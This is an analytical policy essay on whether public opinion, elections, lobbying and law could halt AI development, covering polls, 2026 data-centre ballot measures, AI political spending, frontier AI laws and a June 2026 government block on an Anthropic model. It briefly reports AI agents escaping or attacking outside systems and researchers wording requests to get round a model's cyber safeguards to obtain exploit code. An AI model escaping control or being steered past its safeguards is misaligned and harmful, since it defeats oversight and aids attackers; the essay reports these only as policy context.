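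Limits on use may restrain AI less than they restrained nuclear reactors. Engineers usually learn to build reactors more cheaply by building more of them, and they lost that chance in the United States when orders collapsed. AI companies can learn a great deal from models they never release, so a rule that only kept products off the market could do little to slow progress towards superintelligence.

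Supporters of a halt sometimes make the historical record sound more helpful than it is. The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the United States strictly regulates drugs, housing and childcare, and that every state makes hairdressers pass a licensing exam. These are fair examples of governments slowing things down, but not of governments stopping them. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) looks at four earlier policy regimes as models for a pause, but grants that none governs anything like AI computing power in the way it proposes. It also argues that voluntary measures won't be enough when the rewards for defecting are so large.

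### How much six cases can show

Nobody knows how often valuable technologies get stopped, because no one has listed all the tempting technologies, including those that went ahead. Maas's 160 candidates would be half of the total if there had been 320 tempting technologies, but only 1% if there had been 16,000. AI Impacts found its cases by brainstorming, asking around and searching earlier work for examples of restraint. That is a sensible way to learn how restraint happens, but it can't show how often it happens.

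The missing cases could push the estimate either way. Maas argues that people underestimate restraint because weapons that were built are famous, while histories rarely mention the ones that were rejected, if they do at all. Later observers may also assume that an abandoned project never would have worked. He is probably right, but the list also contains projects that really wouldn't have worked, and counting those as restraint makes opposition look stronger than it was. Some famous long bans are doubtful as well. Sandberg finds little evidence for the comprehensive ban on printing that the Ottoman Empire supposedly kept for three centuries.

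Even the solid cases of restraint, such as thirty years without a human clone or nearly forty years of the Montreal Protocol, are short compared with a forecast that has no end date. Sandberg illustrates Bostrom's completion conjecture with Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator, which was designed in the 1820s and mostly built by 1991. That gap of more than 160 years is much longer than nearly all of these restraints have lasted.

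The size of the potential gains is a more serious difference. AI Impacts estimates that the United States could save $16 billion a year if nuclear power, under better rules, replaced the coal power that supplies a fifth of its electricity. That is about 4% of what Americans spend on electricity. Geoengineering might be worth trillions, but nobody can charge the world for cooler weather. AI Impacts considers who would collect the gains the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show strong resistance to temptation. AI companies can collect the gains from their technology, and no other technology in the table offered its owners an opportunity as large as replacing almost all human labour.

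A ban on superintelligence, however, would prohibit a technology that nobody has yet. CFC makers had to close working production lines, and Germany switched off reactors that were supplying homes. Under most proposals for a halt, people who use AI would keep today's systems and lose only the possible benefits of better ones. Voters may find that easier to accept than losing a service they rely on. But investors have already paid for the future systems, and so have governments that expect to need them against a rival. None of the six cases involved competing great powers giving up a technology that each expected to make it both richer and militarily dominant.

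## How strong public opposition is, and whether it comes in time

Public opinion turned against nuclear power in Italy and GM crops in Europe before governments there gave them up, and most Americans are now uneasy about AI. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow 2026) reports a survey of 2,140 adults conducted on 24–28 September 2026 by AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research institute NORC. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States and 8% too slowly, with a margin of error of 2.9 points. The share who thought it was developing too quickly was 76% among Democrats and 54% among Republicans.

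Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that another 27% thought the pace was about right. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly fewer than half said so about competing with China. So competition with China, the usual argument against stopping, matters less to the public than to the president, although Republicans care about it more than Democrats do.

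People who say AI is developing "too fast" could want anything from a few more safety tests to a ban. To find out how many want a halt, pollsters have to include it as an answer option.

### What people choose when a halt is on offer

Several pollsters have asked about stopping or pausing AI development, and their results range from 21% to 82%. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked about an immediate pause. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compared a ban with other policies, one pair at a time. A Data for Progress poll, reported by the progressive news site Common Dreams, asked about the Sanders–Casar bill. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offered four options for the pace of development, including stopping and slowing down.

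| Poll | Who answered | What they were offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | US adults | An immediate pause until safety is proven | Just under two-thirds in favour |
| AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | No smarter-than-human AI until companies can demonstrate control | 82% agree, 8% disagree |
| Same | Same | A temporary ban on AI more powerful than today's, or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
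| Same | Same | The same ban, or mandatory safety standards | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| Data for Progress, September 2026 | Over 1,300 likely voters | A pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | US adults | Four options for the pace of development | 30% stop until safety can be evaluated, 47% slow down |

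The 82% and 21% figures come from the same people, surveyed on the same two days about fairly similar policies. The ban would have lasted only until research proved more powerful systems safe. It was broader than the statement 82% agreed with, since it covered everything above today's level, but that probably doesn't explain a 61-point gap. People tend to agree with a reasonable-sounding statement when they aren't offered an alternative. And the standards option required companies to prevent AI from evading human control, so voters who chose it could expect safety without giving up the technology.

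Many of those voters might therefore switch to a ban if they came to think standards couldn't keep AI under control. The 63% who preferred a ban to no regulation are a rough upper limit on how many would. But most people choose a milder policy as long as politicians offer one that sounds as if it would work. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

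The pollsters also differ in their methods and in their stake in the result. The AI Policy Institute recruited its sample from online panels that anyone can join, which is generally less reliable than random selection. The Future of Life Institute campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, and its poll found one of the higher levels of support for a pause. Quinnipiac has no such stake, and only 30% of its respondents wanted to stop. But Quinnipiac also offered them a milder option, so the difference may have nothing to do with who ran the poll.

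### The trend since 2023, and opinion abroad

Hostility to AI has not risen steadily. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who think AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Most of the rest think it does equal amounts of harm and good. Quinnipiac, which asks about people's own daily lives, found a sharper recent rise, from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026.

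Young adults' views have changed most. Among people aged 18 to 29, Gallup's figure rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. AP-NORC also found more concern among people under 30 than among those over 60. The AI Policy Institute found the reverse, with 41% of voters under 35 more concerned than excited, compared with 73% of those 65 and over. The questions differ, but such a large reversal suggests that at least one sample is unrepresentative. If young people are the most hostile, opposition will grow as they replace older voters, but that will take decades.

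Polls that compare countries mostly measure hopes and fears about AI rather than support for halting its development. In 2024 the polling company Ipsos found that 83% of its Chinese respondents thought AI products brought more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans. Its Chinese sample was online, and so more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but that is unlikely to explain all of the 44-point gap. The Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, not including China, and found that half of Americans and half of Italians were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% of South Koreans. In a January 2025 YouGov poll for the campaign group ControlAI, 60% of British adults said they would outlaw the development of smarter-than-human AI. The United States may therefore be one of the easier countries in which to build an opposition movement, and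 China one of the harder ones, even before considering that Chinese leaders don't face elections.

### An opinion is not yet a vote

Politicians can safely ignore a majority opinion if the people who hold it vote on other issues. Each month Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem in their own words. In autumn 2026, 26% named the government, 17% the cost of living and 1% computers or technology (Gallup, *Most Important Problem*). *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a September survey of 1,502 registered voters. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last of 13 issues they cared about. Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI regulation, founded the group that commissioned the survey, so the group had no reason to want AI to rank last.

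In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), an April survey of senior congressional staffers, 6% expected AI or data centres to be among voters' top three issues, while 93% named inflation.

These rankings probably understate concern about AI a little. A truck driver who fears losing his job to AI may name the economy when Gallup asks about problems, and 79% of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. But a voter worried about jobs has no particular reason to demand a ban on superintelligence, and might be content with retraining or unemployment pay.

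An issue can also become politically important quickly. When Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on data centres in late 2025, most Democrats who were asked about it said no. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reports that by August 2026, candidates across the political spectrum wanted their states to pause construction. It also describes likely Democratic presidential candidates avoiding his proposal to pause AI itself. Neither party has claimed the issue. AP-NORC found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, and those who preferred one party split almost evenly. A party that took up the cause might benefit, but neither has had to so far.

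### What voters rejected in November

On 3 November 2026, 41 local measures on data centres were on the ballot in ten states. Voters favoured restriction in 40 of them (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected an extra review for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five communities there, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four more banned those that use over 25 megawatts. The largest AI data centres use hundreds. Some of the seven Illinois votes were only advisory.

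Votes on data centres usually happen where somebody is angry about one, so the 40 out of 41 result is weak evidence about the average town. But dislike of data centres is widespread. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which big majorities opposed having one built in their community.

Their reasons were mostly local and had little to do with humans losing control of AI. Trapnell lists water and electricity use, land, noise and pressure on the grid. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) stresses utility costs and pollution. In Texas the argument was largely about money. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico, who won the Senate race there, wanted to end a sales-tax exemption for data centres that was projected to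 cost about $3.3 billion. An organiser in El Paso complained that the people closing schools for lack of money were "also giving billions to data centers".

Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, seems to confirm this. Of 1,397 adults, 65% opposed an AI data centre in their community and 24% supported one. Among opponents, 72% cited electricity costs as a reason, 64% water use and 41% noise. But the pollsters offered only those three reasons, so opponents could not say that they objected to the AI the data centre would run.

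In an AI Policy Institute poll, 57% of voters preferred no local data centres to data centres with no AI-specific rules. When the alternative was a data centre whose AI systems would be subject to rules on safety, transparency, extreme risks and job protection, only 38% preferred none. The rules didn't cover electricity, water or noise, so about a third of the people who wanted a ban gave it up in return for promises about AI. Some of them may just have liked the sound of rules, but this shift is the best available sign that part of the anger at data centres is about the technology.

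Democrats also won control of Congress that day. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says anger over data centres helped shape key races, and notes that well-funded groups favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. In Ohio, Sherrod Brown made the issue central to his successful Senate campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers". But other things explain most of the national result. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), which surveyed some 80,000 voters, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy. PBS News' *How Trump and Republicans lost the 2026 midterm elections* (2026) uses the same survey to describe an electorate exhausted by the president.

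A movement against data centres can still slow AI down, even if its members are angry about something other than AI. If enough towns refuse data centres, computing power becomes scarcer and more expensive. But companies can build in the next county or abroad, and a company that agrees to pay for its own power plant removes the main complaint without changing the models it trains. Brookings' *How rising electric rates could affect the 2026 midterms* (2026) points out that experts disagree about how far data centres are to blame for high electricity bills. A coalition united by anger over those bills could break up once they fall.

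Bostrom expected opposition to come from people who saw machines as a threat to human supremacy or survival. When Quinnipiac polled Americans in September, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. But asked to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to do harm, and 33% worried more about AI agents doing harm by themselves. Although concern about human survival is common, hardly anyone has yet based their vote on it.

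### Warning events

A common fear usually becomes urgent because of an accident. In *After Disaster* (1997), the political scientist Thomas Birkland called such accidents "focusing events". He defined them as sudden, fairly rare events that do harm or show that greater harm is possible. In his definition, the harm also falls on a particular place or group, and the public and policy-makers learn of the event at almost the same time. Because nobody can plan for the news, the side that has been keeping an issue quiet loses its advantage for a while.

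Such an event helps people who already have a proposal get it passed. Congress had argued about liability for oil spills since the 1970s without passing a comprehensive law. In March 1989 the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska, and the Oil Pollution Act became law in August 1990. Where there are no organised advocates, attention tends to fade before anyone agrees on what to do. Advocates of a halt to AI are better placed than they were a few years ago because they now have a draft treaty and a bill.

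Several warning events in 2026 clearly affected people close to AI. Amodei's call for a slowdown, OpenAI's pause in training and the Sanders–Casar bill all followed incidents in which AI agents escaped or attacked outside systems. Some researchers issued public warnings when they resigned.

The effect on everyone else was small. Quinnipiac asked whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, and 55% expected more harm in March and 53% in September, a difference well within the margin of error. The "too fast" figure shows no jump either. An Economist/YouGov poll reported by TechRadar put it at 71% in the spring, and AP-NORC put it at 64% in late September. Those two polls used different methods, so the apparent fall may not be real.

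Birkland's definition suggests why. The incidents were sudden and showed that something worse could happen, but they harmed companies' computer systems rather than the people of one town, and there were no photographs of the damage. The public often learned of them from the developer, which also described how it had responded. A swarm that took over the internet, as Amodei fears, would meet every part of the definition.

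A serious AI incident might still not lead to a halt. Most people worry more about people misusing AI than about AI going rogue, so after a large cyberattack they might blame the criminals or the foreign state behind it. Governments would then have a reason to want stronger AI for defence. Small incidents can also get people used to the danger. A halt probably requires an accident that is plainly caused by the AI itself, severe enough to frighten people who don't follow the subject, and survivable.

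### How much time opposition has

Opponents also need that accident to come early enough. Suppose, for illustration, that each year brings a 20% chance of one. If superintelligence comes five years after human-level AI, the chance of at least one accident in between is 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%. If it comes nine months after, the chance is about 15%. Faster progress may make accidents more frequent, in which case 15% is too low. But a legislature would still have to act in whatever was left of the nine months.

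The gap may be short because AI now helps to build AI. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI's help with the research. A constant doubling of speed would turn a ten-year transition into a five-year one, but an explosion would require each advance to make the next one come sooner.

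The length of software tasks that AI can finish gives a sense of the difference. It doubled about every seven months on average from 2019, and by November 2026 every 3.6 months. Ten more doublings would take AI from tasks of one working week to tasks of about twenty working years. The time this takes depends heavily on whether the doublings speed up or slow down:

| If each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
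|---|---|
| 10% longer than the last | 57 months |
| As long as the last | 36 months |
| 20% less time than the last | 16 months |

In the bottom row, any number of doublings would take at most 18 months, because 3.6 ÷ (1 − 0.8) = 18. A shortage of chips, or something else, would have to break that pattern before long. Task length also exaggerates how useful the models are in real work. But in the bottom row, the whole change happens within the two-year term of a House member elected in November 2026.

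Published forecasts span a wider range than this table. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), goes from AI that matches the best human programmers to superintelligence in about nine months. Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden (2025), of the research group Forethought, estimated that once AI had fully automated research on AI software, there would be about a 60% chance of more than three years of progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of more than ten years of progress in that time. By contrast, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and much knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world. They also doubt that superintelligence is a useful idea.

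These writers disagree mainly about bottlenecks. A million AI researchers working nonstop should make research very fast if it is mostly thinking and coding, but not if they mostly have to wait for large experiments to finish on scarce chips. METR's results partly support both views. It measured a speed-up on well-specified tasks, but the models are still weaker at work that needs judgment, so choosing what to work on may stay slow. Still, the speed-up has come while people are still making those choices, so the slowest forecasts look less likely than they did in 2025.

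Legislatures can act quickly in an emergency. Congress passed the Patriot Act within 45 days of the attacks of 11 September 2001. Italy took longer to respond to Chernobyl, holding its referendum on nuclear power about a year and a half after the accident. Without an emergency, legislatures take much longer. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, and the law came into force in August 2024, with many of its duties starting later. In the United States, President Trump has rejected a slowdown and can veto bills until January 2029, so unless he changes his mind, opponents would need two-thirds of both houses. A movement that planned to win the 2028 election would probably be too late if the fast forecasts for human-level AI are right, but would have several more elections if the slow ones are.

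### Whether dependence weakens opposition

More time doesn't help opponents if people become too reliant on AI to give it up. David Collingridge described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, people have built so much around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

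So far, using AI has not made Americans like it more. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who had used it to research a topic rose from 37% in April 2025 to 51% in March 2026, while the share expecting it to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by eleven points. Gallup found the largest rise in hostility among young adults, whose generation has readily adopted AI. Familiarity could still lead to acceptance later, as it did with many older technologies.

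People who dislike AI may still depend on it, but that gives them little reason to oppose a ban on superintelligence, since most proposals for a halt would leave existing AI running. People whose savings or wages depend on AI continuing to improve have a much stronger reason, and there will be more of them as investment grows. Governments may also oppose a ban if they start counting on AI-driven growth to pay their debts, or on AI defences that have to keep up with AI attacks.

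Job losses could make opposition to AI most widespread just when governments can most easily ignore it. Workers whom AI replaces have a strong reason to oppose it, and 79% of Americans already expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. But workers also lose some of their power when they lose their jobs. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states look after their citizens partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. People who have lost their jobs can still vote, but they can't go on strike, and a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less to fear from angering the unemployed.

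## Profit, lobbying and what governments have done

No large government depends on AI companies for most of its revenue yet, but a halt would already cost many people money. The people with the most to lose are few, rich and well organised, which gives them an advantage over a much larger public that is merely uneasy.

### Why a small group can beat a large one

The economist Mancur Olson explained this advantage in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a large group will share a benefit, a member who works for it spends their own time and money but gets only a tiny part of the benefit, so most members leave the work to others. A small group of companies doesn't have this problem, because each company may gain enough from lobbying to pay for it alone.

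Suppose a $100 million campaign for a halt would cut everyone's risk of dying from AI by one percentage point. A $50 donation pays for one two-millionth of the campaign, so it lowers the donor's own risk by five in a billion. To a donor who values their life at $10 million, that is worth five cents. The same donation is worth about $17 million across 340 million Americans, but the donor has no selfish reason to make it. By contrast, an investor who owns 1% of a $1.5 trillion company would lose $7.5 billion if a halt halved the company's value, so spending $5 million on lobbying would be profitable even if it lowered the chance of a halt by only 0.1 percentage points.

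Olson's argument predicts fewer mass movements than there are, because many people join out of anger or a sense of duty. Congress also sometimes passes laws that benefit the public but impose large costs on an industry, such as the car-safety and clean-air laws of the 1960s and 1970s. The political scientist James Q. Wilson, in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), thought that passing such laws usually took a skilled campaigner and a scandal or crisis.

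### How much money is at stake

The value of the leading AI companies rose quickly in 2026. Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February. In May they valued it at $965 billion (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). It first sold shares to the public on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion and beating the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Later share sales and a private placement brought the total to $119.5 billion (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion*).

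Reports conflict on what the company is now worth. The Straits Times' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) puts its value after the first day of trading at about $1.75 trillion, while Bhuiyan's *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (2026) puts it at $1.3 trillion. Both give a closing price of about $97 a share, so the two values are probably based on different share counts. Even the higher figure is below the $2 trillion that some had expected, and OpenAI has cut the valuation it is seeking to $1.25 trillion.

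These prices depend far more on growth than on current sales. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $14 billion in February 2026, when investors valued the company at 27 times that. OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $20 billion by the end of 2025. A halt could preserve those sales but would remove much of the growth.

Spending on data centres and chips is larger still. At the start of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest a combined $650 billion or so that year. The economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that information-processing equipment and software made up about 4% of American output but accounted for 92% of its growth in the first half of that year. Growth would not necessarily have been near zero without AI, because the United States imports much of the equipment, and Furman noted that without the boom, interest rates and electricity prices would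 probably have been lower, which would have helped other industries. A halt to training wouldn't end all of this construction, because companies also need data centres to run existing models for their customers. But a president deciding on a halt would have to consider that it might cause a recession.

Ordinary savers would share the losses. By late 2025 Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used to train AI, made up 7–8% of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies that many pension funds track. If a halt cut Nvidia's share price in half, a fund tracking the index would lose nearly 4% from that alone. Each saver's loss would be modest, so by Olson's reasoning savers wouldn't organise to prevent it. But politicians know that savers would notice a crash.

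Technology shares fell sharply on 5 November, two days after Democrats won Congress. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes the fall partly to fear that the new Congress would slow AI down and partly to doubts that spending on data centres would pay off. Two weeks later investors bought a record amount of Anthropic's stock, so few of them can have thought a halt was close.

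Tax revenue has so far been a weaker reason for governments to protect AI. AI companies that spend more than they earn pay little tax on profits, and some states give up revenue to attract data centres, as Texas does with its sales-tax exemption. California is an exception because it taxes gains on shares as ordinary income, and many of Anthropic's employees now have shares they can sell.

The profit motive can also favour a slowdown. Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI called for one because they were burning through so much cash. Companies that spend heavily to keep up with one another would all save money by slowing down together, but none would make money from a halt lasting decades.

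### The companies that resist a slowdown

The industry is divided even about the pace of development. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that Hassabis, Microsoft's Satya Nadella, Altman and Musk supported Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it.

ABC News describes Zuckerberg as more optimistic about AI's future and says that some technology leaders resented the idea that their companies couldn't ensure safety on their own. In 2025 Zuckerberg promised to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone, so he would have to give up a public goal if development stopped short of it. He also has less to gain than Amodei from an agreement that preserves the companies' current ranking.

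Huang dismisses the dangers of AI as overblown. His company's interest is easier to see, because Nvidia sells chips to most of the competing laboratories and profits whichever of them wins the race. On 14 September President Trump phoned Huang while he was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles, called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots were not going to take over the world. Trump also asked on social media when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. DuPont came close when it supported phasing out CFCs, but it had substitutes to sell.

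David Sacks offered another explanation for the companies' change of position. He wrote that they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a seriously damaging cyberattack. A company worth over a trillion dollars has a lot to lose in court, so liability gives it a reason to test models carefully and delay risky ones. The incentive gets weaker as the possible harm grows, because a company can't lose more than everything it owns, and nobody could sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

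Executives' fear of disaster doesn't have that limit, since they would die too. A smaller disaster caused by one company could also bring harsh regulation on the whole industry, so each company has a reason to want its rivals regulated. This may explain why so many chief executives supported a coordinated slowdown within days of one another.

### What $79 million bought

The 2026 congressional elections were the first real test of AI money in American politics. Much of it went through super PACs, groups that may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats.

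Some headlines said $250 million, but that includes spending by the cryptocurrency industry, which White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts at $170 million. That $170 million includes the $64 million spent to keep Sherrod Brown out of the Senate, so his victory in Ohio was a defeat for crypto money and is weak evidence about the effect of AI money.

Most of the AI money came from two opposed networks, each with one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Amodei personally gave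 Public First $1 million, while Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that the nonprofit not spend the money on elections. Olson's theory fits this contest only partly, because concentrated wealth paid for both sides, though nobody in the contest spent comparable sums on trying to halt AI development.

The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on the race for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, was running for the Democratic nomination. By Stan's slightly higher count, Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second. Leading the Future got the defeat it wanted with about half of what its opponents spent, which may make other legislators hesitate to write AI laws. But the winner, Micah Lasher, had also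 campaigned on AI safety.

Both networks then became much more cautious. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election, according to Sledge, and Leading the Future mostly supported candidates in safe seats. Supporting such candidates may earn their gratitude, but a group's record of backing them is not evidence that its money helped them win.

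Leading the Future did take a risk in South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it backed the Republican Darline Graham for the Senate. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, while White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counts nearly $4.1 million, including the primary runoff. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, also backed losing Senate candidates in Maine and Michigan. In Colorado, Public First spent $600,000 against the Republican congressman Gabe Evans, who lost his seat.

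These results are weaker evidence than they seem that AI money doesn't sway elections. Democrats did well almost everywhere, so a group that backed Republicans in close races would probably have lost whether or not its advertisements mentioned data centers. It is also hard to change votes with money in general elections. Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2018) combined 49 field experiments and found that, on average, campaign contact in general elections had no effect on which candidate people chose.

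The industry could also spend far more. Its $79 million is about 0.005% of what Anthropic alone was worth at its offering price. Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working, but companies may fight a ban harder than they fight safety tests.

Corporate lobbying tends to be more successful when few voters are paying attention. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several investors opposed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a milder law. By contrast, when Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws in July 2025, governors and parents' groups objected loudly, and the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A ban on superintelligence would get at least as much attention, so quiet lobbying might not be enough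 to defeat it. But lobbyists could weaken it through the details of its definitions and enforcement, which would get much less attention.

### What legislatures have passed

Congress has passed no comprehensive AI safety law. In June 2026, Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* described Democrats as divided over whether to compromise with Republicans or pursue sweeping regulation, with a leading House Democrat undercutting a bipartisan draft. In September, after the summer's incidents and Amodei's warning, congressional leaders agreed that action was needed, but Garekar found that they had no firm plans.

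Three large states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53, the milder law that followed the veto, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A similar Illinois law takes effect at about the same time. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits.

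The European Union's AI Act goes further in one respect, because it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk and requires the developer to assess and reduce that risk. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines or by ordering a model off the European market. But the Act doesn't cover research and testing before release, so a company could build a superintelligence and use it internally without selling it in Europe. The Commission has also been loosening other parts of the law. In November 2025 it proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring software until as late as December 2027.

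| Law | In force | Main duties for frontier developers | Limit on capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | None |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish safety plans, report serious incidents within 72 hours | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar, with independent audits from 2028 | None |
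| EU AI Act | In stages since 2024 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | None, but the Commission can remove a model from the market |

These laws would give a government more information about what it might want to stop, but none of them slows development much. The maximum penalty for a first violation in New York is $1 million, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size. President Trump still considers state laws enough of a nuisance that he signed an order in December 2025 to challenge them in court.

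### The June 2026 block

The strongest action any government has taken against a frontier model did not rely on any of these laws. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Claude Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners who defend computer systems.

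Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way to word requests that got around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reports that Amazon took its concerns to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 became available, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter ordered the company to suspend access to the model for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. It couldn't check its users' nationality, so that evening it switched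 off Fable 5 and a second model for everyone.

The two sides disagreed about how dangerous the flaw was. Sacks said it could make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused the government's request to fix the model or withdraw it. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* quotes an unnamed White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that another official accused the company of "recklessness".

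Anthropic said that the flaws the model had found were minor and that other public models could find them too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later reported tests in which several weaker models identified the same vulnerabilities and every model tested, including the small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could write the same attack code. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter.

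Other motives may have played a part. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare, and the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a "supply-chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* mentions another claim that the real trigger was Anthropic sharing a powerful version of the model with a South Korean telecoms company without the White House's permission.

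### Whether using a model is an export

The government relied on export-control law, which restricts the goods and technology that American companies may send to foreigners. The Commerce Department can require a licence for a particular export by writing privately to the company. The requirement takes effect at once, without public consultation. According to Just Security, the department had used such letters fairly regularly to control exports of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, says this case was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

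It is unclear whether the law reaches that far. Telling a foreigner in California about a controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's country. But somebody who uses Fable over the internet sends a question and gets an answer, and never sees the model's weights, the billions of numbers that make it work. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. In January 2026 the House had passed a bill to cover remote access, which suggests its members didn't think existing law did.

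The government could reply that users can copy much of a model's ability through distillation, which means training another model on its answers to huge numbers of questions. According to the essay in the *Harvard Law Review*, this reply is unconvincing because the rules don't treat a finished program as an export of its source code, even though somebody could laboriously reconstruct the code from it. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later.

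### How the block ended

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than a hundred American companies and agencies. The letter, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, also exempted the foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. On 30 June the department removed the remaining controls, and Fable was available again the next day, nineteen days after the order.

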